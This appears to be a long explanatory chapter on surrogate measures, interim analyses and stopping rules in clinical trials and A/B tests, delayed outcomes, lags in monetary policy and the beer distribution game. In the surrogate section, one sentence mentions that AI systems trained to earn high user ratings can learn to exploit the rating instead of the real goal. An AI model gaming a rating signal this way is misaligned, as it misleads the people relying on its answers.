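Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. Suppose a shop's records show that one in ten people who click on its adverts buys something. A typical advert shown to 1,000 people gets 50 clicks and five sales. The shop then starts paying its copywriter by the click, and he writes a misleading headline that gets 200 clicks. At the recorded rate, 200 clicks would lead to 20 sales. But the extra 150 people have no interest in the product, so the shop still makes only five sales, and the share of clickers who buy falls to one in 40.

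The old records were accurate, but they described clicks on honest adverts. The new advert changes the number of clicks without changing interest in the product, so the relation between clicks and sales that the surrogate index relies on no longer holds.

A program can produce the same result without any intention to deceive. For example, software might choose the five adverts with the most clicks from a set of 100. If 95 are honest and get between 20 and 80 clicks per 1,000 viewers, while five are misleading and get 200, the software picks only the misleading ones, even if more clicks mean more sales among the honest adverts. The more strongly a process selects for a surrogate, the more likely it is to pick cases where the surrogate doesn't predict the outcome. User ratings of AI answers, which a later section examines, carry this risk when developers train systems to earn high ratings.

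Accelerated approval also gives companies a reason to favour drugs that do well on a surrogate, because they can sell a drug that shrinks tumours before anyone knows whether it prolongs life. The counts above cannot show how far companies have done so, since tumour shrinkage may have been a poor guide to survival from the start.

Using several surrogates reduces the problem. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the shop's website, since visitors who clicked by mistake will soon leave. Similarly, teachers gain less from drilling pupils for any one test when the school uses several different ones. But a copywriter who is paid based on clicks and time spent on the site will still look for ways to increase both.

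The more dependable safeguard is to keep measuring the outcome, at least for a random sample of cases, and to re-estimate how the surrogate relates to it. A shop that keeps counting sales will see the share of clickers who buy fall from 10% to 2.5%. But if it sells sofas, and customers take three weeks to decide, it will pay for three weeks of misleading adverts before it sees the fall.

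## What goes wrong when results are checked as they come in?

Shop owners tracking sales and doctors testing a drug will both want to check their results often. Statisticians use the term "interim look" for an analysis made before all the planned data have arrived. Interim looks can save lives, as when the arrhythmia trial's safety board found that two drugs were killing patients. But each look is also another chance to mistake luck for an effect. When outcomes are delayed, results that are still pending can also overturn a conclusion that seemed safe.

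### More looks, more false positives

Suppose investigators compare two equally good treatments. They call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large in no more than 5% of trials. If they test once, at the end, they will wrongly declare one treatment better in one trial out of twenty. If they instead test after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as a result is significant, a large enough chance difference at any of the five tests will produce a false positive.

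If the five tests used separate patients, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The true figure is lower because each test includes all the earlier patients, so its result tends to resemble the one before. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the problem mathematically in 1969, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures:

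| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited checks, the chance of a false positive reaches 100%. The difference between two equal treatments, measured in standard errors, rises and falls as data come in, and it will eventually cross any fixed threshold if the trial never ends. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) discusses the same problem in A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and can check the results at any time.

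Pocock also surveyed the people running cancer trials. Of 40 who replied, 33 had analysed results during the trial, most of them every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Stopping boundaries

Investigators can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's method uses the same significance threshold at every look: 2.94% for two planned looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten.

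Pocock illustrated this with a lymphoma trial that compared two drugs with a combination of three. At the first of five analyses, in January 1973, tumours had shrunk in 3 of 14 patients on two drugs and 5 of 11 on three (21% and 45%). By November the difference had almost vanished, with 18 of 40 and 17 of 36. At the last analysis, in October 1974, the counts were 23 of 67 and 31 of 59 (34% and 53%). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. That would be significant in a single test, but with five analyses the threshold is 1.58%. He called the result interesting but inconclusive.

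Another method, from O'Brien and Fleming, sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later, when the figures are more stable. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, planned three analyses using this method.

| Analysis | Pocock's level for three looks | Level in the dialysis trial |
|---|---|---|
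| After 90 deaths | 2.21% | 0.15% |
| After 180 deaths | 2.21% | 1.81% |
| After 270 deaths | 2.21% | 4.37% |

The significance levels in the last column add up to more than 5%, but the overall risk of a false positive does not exceed 5%, because a trial that reaches significance by chance at one look would often have reached it at the next look too. The final test is almost as easy to pass as a single test would have been. Because the trial could stop early, it was planned with 560 patients instead of 546 to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference.

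Both methods require investigators to fix the number of looks in advance. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how Lan and DeMets removed this restriction in 1983. In their method, the investigators choose a function before the trial that sets how much of the 5% they may have used by the time any given share of the information has been collected. In the dialysis trial, for instance, the levels correspond to using 0.15 percentage points by the first look, about 1.9 by the second and all five by the end. If the safety board meets early or adds a meeting, a statistician uses the function to find how much the board may have used by then and calculates the boundary to match.

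### Stopping at a high point

Boundaries limit how often a useless treatment passes. They do not stop investigators from overestimating a treatment that works.

Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points. Investigators check the results after 100 patients in each group, when the standard error of the difference is 7 points. They stop the trial if the observed gain is at least 2.5 standard errors, or 17.5 points, and otherwise continue to 200 patients in each group. About one in seven such trials will stop early, and the average observed gain in those trials will be 21 points, twice the true gain. Their estimates are too high because a trial can stop early only if chance has added at least 7.5 points to the true gain.

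Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, looked for this exaggeration in published research. They collected trials stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, and used systematic reviews to find trials of the same questions that had not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. This left 91 trials that had stopped early and 424 that had not, covering 63 questions.

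For each question, the researchers calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. They divided the relative risk in the trials stopped early by the relative risk in the other trials. The pooled ratio was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment cut a risk by 20% in the other trials, the cut in the stopped trials would on average be 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials showed no significant benefit when pooled.

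The gap depended on how many events, such as deaths or strokes, the stopped trial had recorded. Large gaps, with a ratio below 0.75, occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events. This fits the recovery example, since the standard error is larger with less data and reaching the boundary takes more luck. After the researchers adjusted for the number of events, whether a trial had used a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

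### The dispute over stopped trials

Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) replied in a letter, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, that the comparison rests on a logical error. Trials are in the stopped group because their results were good, so that group will look better whatever the treatment's true effect. Berry and colleagues compared this to a clinical trial that waits to see which patients recover, then puts them in the treatment group and the rest in the control group. In their view, early stopping does not cause substantive bias.

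The recovery example supports their objection to the comparison. Every trial in it has the same true gain of 10 points, but the trials that stop early average 21 and those that continue average 9, because the luckiest trials have stopped. Comparing the two groups therefore exaggerates the error in the stopped trials. In a separate letter, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that leaving stopped trials out of a review would be a mistake. The example supports this too, because the average over all the trials, weighted by number of patients, is exactly 10 points.

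But a doctor who reads about a single stopped trial still sees a gain of about 21 points. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed to a second comparison, between the stopped trials and all trials including the stopped ones. This gave a ratio of 0.85, and they thought the truth might lie between 0.71 and 0.85. They also doubted that real reviews average out the luck as well as they should in theory. An early success may discourage other researchers from running the trials that would have corrected it, and journals may be more willing to publish it. Five leading journals had published 68% of the stopped trials, compared with 30% of the others.

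Berry, Carlin and Connor thus have a good argument against using 0.71 to measure the bias, but the warning to readers of a stopped trial still applies. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept it and propose that investigators correct the estimate with existing methods, which few use. They treat the decision to stop as a separate question. If a treatment clearly saves lives, investigators can hardly keep withholding it from half the patients to measure its benefit more precisely. Another letter, from Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, gives the example of a trial that added radiotherapy to chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus. Recruitment stopped at 90 patients, and 30% of those given both treatments were alive after three years, compared with none of those given chemotherapy alone.

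### Why Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

Some Bayesian statisticians hold that the number of looks should not affect the conclusion. Their calculation uses only the results and the prior, which is the starting distribution for the size of the effect. Two investigators with the same prior and the same 200 results must therefore reach the same conclusion, even if one looked once and the other looked ten times. The false positive rate depends on what would have happened in imaginary repetitions of the trial, which these Bayesians do not regard as evidence about the drug.

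Checking results often cannot guarantee the conclusion an investigator wants either. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, report an argument for this based on the rule about expected evidence. If the probability that a drug works is 94% now, it will on average still be 94% after the next patient, so an investigator who is waiting for 95% may never see it. Mathematicians call a quantity that obeys this rule a martingale.

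This protection depends on the prior being accurate. If the true effects of new drugs vary as the prior describes, and investigators stop a trial and approve the drug once the probability that it works exceeds 95%, then at least 95% of the drugs they approve will work, however often they check the results. But if useless drugs are more common than the prior implies, frequent checks will lead investigators to approve too many of them.

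Zhou and Ji calculated how often a drug with no effect would pass this test in a trial of up to 1,000 patients. They first used a broad prior, centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as patients' outcomes. The false positive rate was 5% with one look, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 39% with a look after every patient. Under the broad prior, about a third of drugs shift the average outcome, for better or worse, by more than the standard deviation of patients' outcomes, so the estimated effect stays close to the average of even a few good early results. With five looks, the rate stayed at 5% if the prior's standard deviation was only 0.054 times that of patients' outcomes. Someone with that prior expects nearly all effects to be small and needs much more evidence to believe in a large one.

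A suitable prior also corrects the exaggerated estimate. If a trial stopped with an estimated gain of 21 points and a standard error of 7, a Bayesian whose prior for the gain is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 7 points would halve the estimate to 10.5. The correction is the same whether the trial planned one look at the data or ten. With a very broad prior, the estimate would stay close to 21.

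The Bayesian argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the prior, as it did with the new dye. Regulators generally want any design to control the false positive rate. The trial of the BNT162b2 vaccine against COVID-19 used Bayesian methods with four planned interim looks, and its designers still chose the boundaries to keep that rate at 2.5%.

### Patients who have not yet responded

If patients take weeks or months to respond, some of those already treated will have no result at an interim analysis. Investigators can leave these patients out of the calculation, which avoids the error of the crude estimate. But if they then stop the trial, the missing results will keep arriving after the decision. In the ASCLEPIOS stroke trial, the monitoring board recommended ending recruitment after 140 responses, when another 89 patients had incomplete records.

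Pocock had already warned that late results could contradict the reason for stopping. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) illustrates the problem with a trial of a cholesterol treatment. Doctors recruit 16 patients a month and measure each patient's cholesterol after four weeks, so about 16 results are pending at each look. Suppose the boundary for success at the first look is a Z of 2.3, where Z is the observed benefit divided by its standard error. The investigators find a Z of 2.4 and stop, but Z falls to 2.1 when the pending results come in. Standard boundaries aren't designed for data that arrive after the stop, so they can't be used to decide whether the treatment has passed.

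Such a fall can happen without bad results. With 28 patients included in the look and another 16 pending, Z would drop from 2.4 to 2.1 if the late patients benefited about a sixth as much as the first 28, and to 1.9 if they did not benefit at all. A Z of 1.9 is below 1.96, the usual threshold for a trial with a single analysis, so the trial would no longer count as a success.

Hampson and Jennison's solution is to separate the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment. At look k, the investigators do the following:

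1. They stop recruiting if Z is at or above an upper boundary u_k, or at or below a lower boundary l_k. Otherwise they continue to the next look.
2. If they have stopped, they wait until every patient already in the trial has a result.
3. They calculate Z again from all the results and declare the treatment effective if it is at least c_k.

They choose all these boundaries before the trial so that the false positive rate of the whole procedure stays at the permitted level. In Hampson and Jennison's design for the cholesterol trial, c_k is well below u_k. It can even fall below 1.96, but requiring at least 1.96 makes the design only slightly worse. With c_k at 1.96, a final Z of 2.1 would count as a success and 1.9 as a failure, with no need to debate the result afterwards.

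Full reversals are rare under this design, with a probability of at most 1%. Waiting for the late results matters most when the first result is borderline. Suppose a two-stage trial has a delay 30% as long as its recruitment period, and Z is exactly on the upper boundary at the first look. The late results will then prevent a false success 54% of the time if the treatment is useless, and wrongly overturn a success only 4% of the time if the treatment has the effect the trial was designed to detect.

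### How delay reduces the saving

Investigators check results early partly to expose fewer patients to an inferior treatment. Delayed results make this less effective because patients keep joining while the results come in. Hampson and Jennison calculated the average reduction in the number of patients compared with a trial that has a single analysis. With immediate results, the reduction is 23.5% with two analyses, 29.6% with three and 33.7% with five. If the delay is a tenth of the recruitment period, the reduction with three analyses falls to about 22%. If it is a quarter, about half of the reduction is lost.

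These figures are for the best possible designs. Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, studied more conventional ones and found that at least half of the expected saving is lost once the delay exceeds a quarter of the recruitment period. The loss is greater when recruitment speeds up during the trial, as it often does when more hospitals join.

In one example, a trial recruits eight patients a month up to a maximum of 200, and each result takes a year. The first look requires 66 results. By the time the last of these arrives, another 96 patients have joined, so stopping then reduces recruitment by only 38. The second look requires 134 results, and by then recruitment is complete.

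When outcomes are delayed, interim looks can increase the number of patients a trial recruits instead of reducing it. Mukherjee and colleagues examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months and measure the outcome after 24 weeks. The public record did not give the number of looks, so they assumed three, with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. All 220 patients would have joined before the first look, while a trial with a single analysis would have needed only 214.

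Even so, a trial with interim looks still finishes sooner on average, which matters to patients waiting for the treatment. When delays are long, holding the first look later in the trial reduces the loss, as does anything that reduces the number of pending patients. Hampson and Jennison cite a trial in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome after 12 weeks instead of 26 would have cut that number from 208 to 48. But slower recruitment postpones the final answer, and the 12-week measurement is useful only if it is a good surrogate for the 26-week one. They also show how to use an early measurement to make the interim estimate more precise while still basing the conclusion on the late outcome. For example, a trial of a drug for brittle bones could use bone density after one year to help decide when to stop recruiting, and then judge the drug by fractures over five years.

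### When one treatment works faster

A treatment can also change how soon outcomes appear. Suppose a shop offers one group of customers a discount and charges another group of the same size full price. In the discount group, 100 customers buy on the first day for $6 each, and nobody buys later. In the full-price group, ten customers a day buy for $10 each, for ten days. After one day, the discount group leads by $600 to $100. The groups are level after six days, and after ten the full-price group finishes ahead by $1,000 to $600.

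The early lead is real, so a stricter boundary would not remove it. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) shows the same pattern with 500 simulated participants, where the treatment leads at first but ends up well behind. The treatment brings purchases forward, but 35% of treated participants never buy, compared with 20% of the others, and those who do buy spend less than untreated buyers.

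One proposed method for monitoring such an experiment continuously estimates, at each moment, how much more or less revenue the company would have had by then if everyone so far had received the treatment than if no one had. The method surrounds this estimate with a confidence sequence, a running interval designed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the experiment. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single moment chosen in advance.

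Confidence sequences usually require the error in the estimate to be a martingale, so that nobody can predict which way it will move. Lindon and Kallus prove that when outcomes are delayed, the error in the estimated difference between two groups is in general not a martingale, no matter what information we treat as known at each moment.

A single customer is enough to see why. She would spend $6 on day one with the discount, or $10 on day ten without it, and a coin toss decides which offer she gets. Each group contains half of the customers, so the shop doubles every purchase to estimate what everyone would have spent with that group's offer.

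| | She gets the discount | She pays full price |
|---|---|---|
| True difference after day one | +$6 | +$6 |
| Estimated difference after day one | +$12 | $0 |
| Error after day one | +$6 | −$6 |
| True difference after day ten | −$4 | −$4 |
| Estimated difference after day ten | +$12 | −$20 |
| Error after day ten | +$16 | −$16 |

On average the error is zero on both days. But if the error is +$6 on day one, she must have got the discount, so the error is certain to grow to +$16. This happens whatever information we treat as known, because that always includes the error's own past. If she would have bought on the same day with either offer, both parts of the error would have appeared together, and there would have been no later change to predict.

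Continuous monitoring is possible despite this result. The error for each group on its own can still be a martingale, so Lindon and Kallus calculate a separate confidence sequence for each group's total. They allow each sequence a 2.5% chance of failing and add the two margins of error to get the margin for the difference between the totals.

The method's drawback is a wider interval. In 200 simulated random assignments, the interval for the difference contained the true value throughout in 99% of cases, more than the guaranteed 95%, so it was wider than necessary. If both groups vary equally, the formula makes the interval at least two thirds wider than an ordinary interval designed for a single check. To get the same precision, a company would need nearly three times as many customers. Most of the extra width is usual for methods that allow results to be checked at any time. Lindon and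 Kallus show that, in large experiments, adding the two margins gives an interval no wider than the standard cautious allowance for the difference would. Their method also cannot yet use predictions about individual customers to narrow the interval.

The interval also does not predict which offer will win. After day one, a correct interval would show the discount ahead. Lindon and Kallus therefore do not intend it as a rule for declaring a winner early. They suggest that in many cases companies should keep monitoring until they have observed every customer for a period fixed in advance.

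Companies have more reason to act early when the outcome is harmful. Lindon and Kallus applied the method to a real test of new software, in which devices could run out of memory minutes or hours after starting. It detected an increase in these failures with the new version almost immediately, early enough for engineers to withdraw it before most users received it. In principle, the method could have given the same warning about a version that made the same devices fail sooner without making more of them fail. But withdrawing a sound version for a few days usually does much less harm than releasing a faulty one to everyone.

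## Why do people react wrongly to slow indicators?

An engineer who withdraws a faulty version of a program can see within hours whether the failures stop. A central bank that raises interest rates to bring down inflation may wait two years or more for the full effect, and the statistics it relies on are out of date. People who rely on slow indicators tend to keep correcting an error after they have done enough to remove it. They also learn little from the result, because by the time it appears they can no longer tell which of their actions produced it.

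### Economic statistics

Unemployment is a lagging indicator. When sales fall, a firm usually cuts overtime before it lays anyone off, because it would have to find and train new workers once business picked up. In a recovery, it lengthens shifts before it hires. The US economy stopped shrinking in June 2009, when unemployment was 9.5%, but unemployment kept rising and reached 10% in October. Anyone who judged the economy by unemployment that autumn would have thought it was still getting worse.

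Output figures have a different weakness, because they are first published while many of the data are still missing. Government statisticians release a first estimate of GDP, the value of everything a country produces, about a month after each quarter ends. They fill the gaps with projections and revise the estimate for years afterwards. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By 2011, it had revised that figure to 8.9%.

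These problems help to explain why recessions can go undeclared for so long. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, decides when each recession began and ended. The latest turning point listed in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* was the start of an expansion in November 2001. Eleven months later, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* declared that this expansion had ended in December 2007, which meant the country had already been in recession for almost a year.

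The evidence had been contradictory. Estimates available in December 2008 showed that GDP had risen in each of the first two quarters of that year, and sales by manufacturers and traders had not peaked until June. But company payrolls had fallen every month since December 2007, so in this recession employment gave an earlier signal than output. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) gives data revisions as one reason the committee can take a year or more to declare a recession.

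Other announcements came just as late. *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list on committee member Jeffrey Frankel's website, dates the announcement of the previous recession to 26 November 2001, the month that recession ended. The committee announced the recession's end in July 2003. Policymakers don't wait for these announcements, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had been cutting interest rates since September 2007. But policymakers have to work from the same figures as the committee.

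Some lagging indicators are useful because they help to cause the next turn. Interest rates, production costs and debts keep rising late in a boom, which eventually discourages firms from investing. Moore (1983), in *When Lagging Indicators Lead*, found that in the United States between 1885 and 1975, upturns in such measures came an average of 17 months before downturns in the leading indicators, but the interval ranged from 3 to 90 months. How early the lagging group turned correlated at only 0.35 with how early the leading group did. Excluding four unusually long booms and slumps raises the correlation to 0.81, but in those four, a forecaster relying on the pattern would have expected the turn years too soon.

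### Inside and outside lags

Economists divide the delay in economic policy into two parts. The inside lag runs from a change in the economy to the government's or central bank's response, including the time to notice the change and decide what to do. The outside lag runs from the response to its effect. Tax changes usually have a long inside lag, because a legislature has to pass them. A central bank can change its interest rate on the day it decides to, but then has to wait for borrowers, employers and shops to react.

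The economist Milton Friedman argued that these lags are "long and variable", and that attempts to steady the economy can therefore make it less stable. A measure suited to this year's slump may not take effect until next year's boom. He concluded that US policy had done more to destabilise the economy than to steady it, and proposed that the central bank let the money supply grow at a constant rate.

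He also gave the argument a mathematical form. Let σ_X be the standard deviation of national income without any policy, σ_Z the standard deviation of the policy's effects, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

variance of income with the policy = σ_X² + σ_Z² + 2ρσ_Xσ_Z

The policy steadies income only if ρ < −σ_Z/(2σ_X), where ρ is the correlation between the policy's effects and the swings income would have had without it, and σ_Z and σ_X are the standard deviations of the effects and the swings. If the effects are as large as the swings, the correlation has to be below −0.5. With random timing, the correlation is zero, and a policy of that size doubles the variance of income.

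Suppose that income rises and falls in a smooth four-year cycle, and that a policy's effect on income is an equal and opposite cycle, which may be delayed. With no delay, the two cancel out. With a delay of eight months, income swings as widely as it would with no policy, and with a delay of a year the swings are 41% wider.

The same formula supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. As long as the correlation is even slightly negative, a small enough policy will reduce the variance. In the four-year cycle, the correlation is negative for any delay shorter than a year. A delay that short is therefore a reason to respond less, and only a longer one is a reason not to respond at all.

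A long but constant lag would be easier to deal with, since a central bank could base its decisions on forecasts for the right date. Friedman's evidence that the lag varies came from 18 business cycles. *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015), a blog post on monetary economics, quotes his figures. On average, growth in the money supply peaked about 16 months before business did, but the interval ranged from 6 to 29 months. For troughs, the average was about 12 months and the range was 4 to 22. The averages may exaggerate the lag, because the growth rate of the money supply peaks before the money supply itself does, but the wide ranges are a bigger problem for anyone trying to time a policy.

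### How long do interest rates take to affect prices?

In *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, Havránek and Rusnák (2012) collected 198 estimates of how prices respond over time to an unexpected rise in interest rates, drawn from 67 studies of 30 countries. After correcting for what they regarded as faulty methods, they found that it takes 29 months on average, with a standard deviation of 19 months, for prices to fall furthest below what they would otherwise have been. Most central banks with an inflation target plan 12 to 24 months ahead.

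The average combines two groups of estimates. In 100 of them, prices fell and then levelled off or recovered, reaching their lowest point after 18 months on average. In the other 98, prices were still falling when the estimate ended, usually after five years. Havránek and Rusnák recorded the final month as the lag, which gave this group an average of 49 months. These lags are right-censored, like the survival times of the hospital's pending patients, so the true lags may be longer. These estimates may also come from badly specified models, and researchers often consider them implausible.

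The lag also differed between countries. It was about 25 to 50 months in large developed economies, including 42 in the United States, and 10 to 20 months in newer members of the European Union. Havránek and Rusnák think the effect takes longer in financially developed countries because banks there are better at protecting themselves against surprises.

A later and larger review, *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests* (Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues), used nearly 5,000 estimates from 409 studies. It supports a long lag but also finds a weak effect. On average, raising interest rates by one percentage point lowered prices by up to 0.75%, with the largest effect after four to five years. But researchers were more likely to report results that were statistically significant and agreed with theory. Correcting for this reduced the largest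 average effect to about 0.15%. A central bank would find it very hard to see an effect that small and slow in its own monthly figures.

Taeyoung Doh and Andrew Foerster made the best statistical case that the lag has shortened, in work published by the Kansas City Fed in December 2022. They argued that the official interest rate is a poor record of when policy changes, because the Fed now announces its plans and markets react at once. They therefore used a measure based on the rates that governments, firms and households pay. It had already risen by about two percentage points by February 2022, although the Fed did not raise its own rate until March. Before 2009, inflation responded most strongly more than three years after a rise in this measure, compared with one year after a rise since 2009. The estimate for the later period was very uncertain, though, and they found no significant change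 in how unemployment responds.

Drawing on this work, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Fed, estimated in *Big Shocks Travel Fast* (2023) that advance announcements had cut about six months from the usual lag of 12 to 24 months. He added that people ignore small changes in interest rates but react quickly to large ones, and that firms change their prices more often when inflation is high. He concluded that the steep rate increases of 2022 had probably already had most of their effect, and that a central bank that paused to wait for the rest might be waiting for something that had already happened.

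Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, told Axios (*In monetary policy, it's all about the lags*, 2023) that markets react at once but leases and salaries take much longer to change, and that it was probably an overstatement to say the lags in monetary policy were over. The Fed raised rates once more that month and then stopped, and inflation continued to fall. This fits Daly's view, but supply problems left over from the pandemic were also easing, so the fall in inflation doesn't settle whether she was right.

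Announcements can also lengthen the inside lag. Waller (2026), in *Two Thoughts on the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, recalls that in September 2020 the Fed promised to keep its rate near zero until inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it for some time. When inflation rose quickly in 2021, this promise delayed the rate increases. That delay came before the announcements that saved about six months.

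### Correcting the same error twice

Suppose a caretaker can warm or cool a swimming pool by any amount within an hour, and the pool has been one degree too warm all morning. Every hour, he corrects the full error he sees on the thermometer. If the thermometer is up to date, he cools the pool by one degree and the error is gone.

If the thermometer shows the temperature of two hours ago, the same rule fails. He cools the pool by one degree, which is exactly right, but for the next two hours the reading is still one degree too high. He therefore cools it by another degree each time, and the pool is then two degrees too cold. When the cold finally shows on the thermometer, he makes the same mistake in the other direction, and on a larger scale. If x is the error and k is the share of the visible error that he removes, then

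x(next hour) = x(now) − k × x(two hours ago)

The table gives the error in degrees for this rule and for three alternatives.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He removes the whole visible error | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| He removes a quarter of it | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| He removes all of it, but allows for his last two corrections | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
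| He removes all of it, but allows only for his last correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the top row the swings keep growing, and by hour 16 the pool is 11 degrees too warm. Removing a quarter of the visible error overshoots only slightly, and the error then fades. However, this correction starts more slowly, leaving the pool still half a degree too warm after two hours. With a reading two hours old, the swings die out as long as k is below about 0.62. For a reading d hours old, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). With a reading four hours old, the caretaker can safely remove only about a third of the error he sees.

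Instead of making smaller corrections, the caretaker can also respond in full if he remembers what he has already done. At hour 1 the thermometer still shows one degree too much, but he knows that he has cooled the pool by one degree since that reading was accurate, so he makes no further change.

This works only if he knows how long the lag is. In the bottom row, he believes the reading is one hour old when it is two, so he forgets one correction too soon and the swings grow again. A central bank can make the same mistake if it expects a rate rise to take effect in 12 months when it takes 24. Since nobody knows the lag of monetary policy to within a year, a central bank has reason to keep track of its past decisions and to respond only partially.

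### The beer game

In the 1980s John Sterman, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested whether people keep track of actions that have not yet taken effect. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) describes his experiment with the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT had developed for teaching. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which decides how much to brew.

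Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive after a player orders it, and longer if the supplier has run out. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Each player bets $1, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot.

Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the game ends at around week 36. A chain would cope easily if it doubled its orders once and added a little to refill its stocks.

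Sterman collected the records of 48 games with 192 players, including students and senior executives, and analysed the 11 games, with 44 players, whose hand-kept records were accurate enough. Teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have cost $204. The true gap may be larger, because the games with inaccurate records tended to cost more.

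In all 11 teams, stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Although customers never ordered more than eight cases a week, orders peaked at an average of 15 a week from retailers, 19 from wholesalers, 27 from distributors and 32 at the factories. Unfilled orders typically peaked between weeks 20 and 25, and unwanted stock peaked about five weeks later.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

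order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1. At 0, the player forgets every order until it arrives, like a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. The average β was 0.34, and only five players had a value above two thirds. The rule explained 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders.

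One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. This player ignored beer already on order, and so ordered about two thirds of the missing beer three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. The distributor's orders peaked at 20 cases a week, but the player's reached 50, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. At another factory, the distributor's orders rose to 50 cases a week. The player there counted all the beer on order and ordered about a third of the shortage each week, and the factory's orders swung slightly less than the distributor's.

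Sterman inferred β from the players' orders and did not ask them to explain their decisions. A retailer who suspected that the wholesaler would run out might have had a reason to order extra. Other experiments removed some reasons of this kind. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports an earlier single-player game in which people decided how much to invest in a simulated economy. They had perfect information, no time limit and no partners to distrust, but they produced large cycles and failed to allow for investments they had already ordered.

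In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players in a supply chain game in advance how likely each level of customer demand was. Orders still swung more widely further up the chain. In their second experiment, players could also see each other's stocks, which reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Training alone does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Wu and Katok found that teaching players how the game works improved the chain's performance only if they could then talk to each other.

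Real supply chains show a similar pattern. Between 1947 and 1987, US production of raw materials fluctuated around its trend by 10%, compared with about 6% for consumer goods, and its fluctuations came a few months after those in consumer goods. Sterman suggests that managers don't know how much their competitors have ordered. For example, a developer may know how many offices her own company is building but not that six other companies are building in the same district. Sterman considers it unlikely that managers forget their own orders, and these figures don't prove that they do.

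### Learning from late results

Sterman found that most players learned the wrong lesson from their mistakes. After each game, he asked them to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and they blamed this swing in demand for their losses. Some refused to believe the true figures. Many said that better forecasts of demand would have helped, but a player who ignores the beer already on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

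The pool caretaker could honestly reach such a conclusion. In the top row of the table, he warms the pool by one degree after hour 4, and the next reading is a degree colder than the last. If he doesn't know about the lag, he will think that the heater is broken or that someone has let in cold water. Unlike the students in the desk and bus experiments, who knew how the delay worked, he has to discover it from readings that his own earlier corrections have distorted.

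Late results also tend to be incomplete, which can make people too confident. In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) explained how people can keep trusting a poor method because they rarely see the evidence against it. Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 70 of the 100 would do the job well. Even if his interviews are no better than drawing lots, about 14 of the 20 will do well. He will remember 14 successes and 6 failures, but never find out that about 56 of the 80 people he rejected would have done well too. Training the new employees raises his apparent success rate further, even though it has nothing to do with how he chose them.

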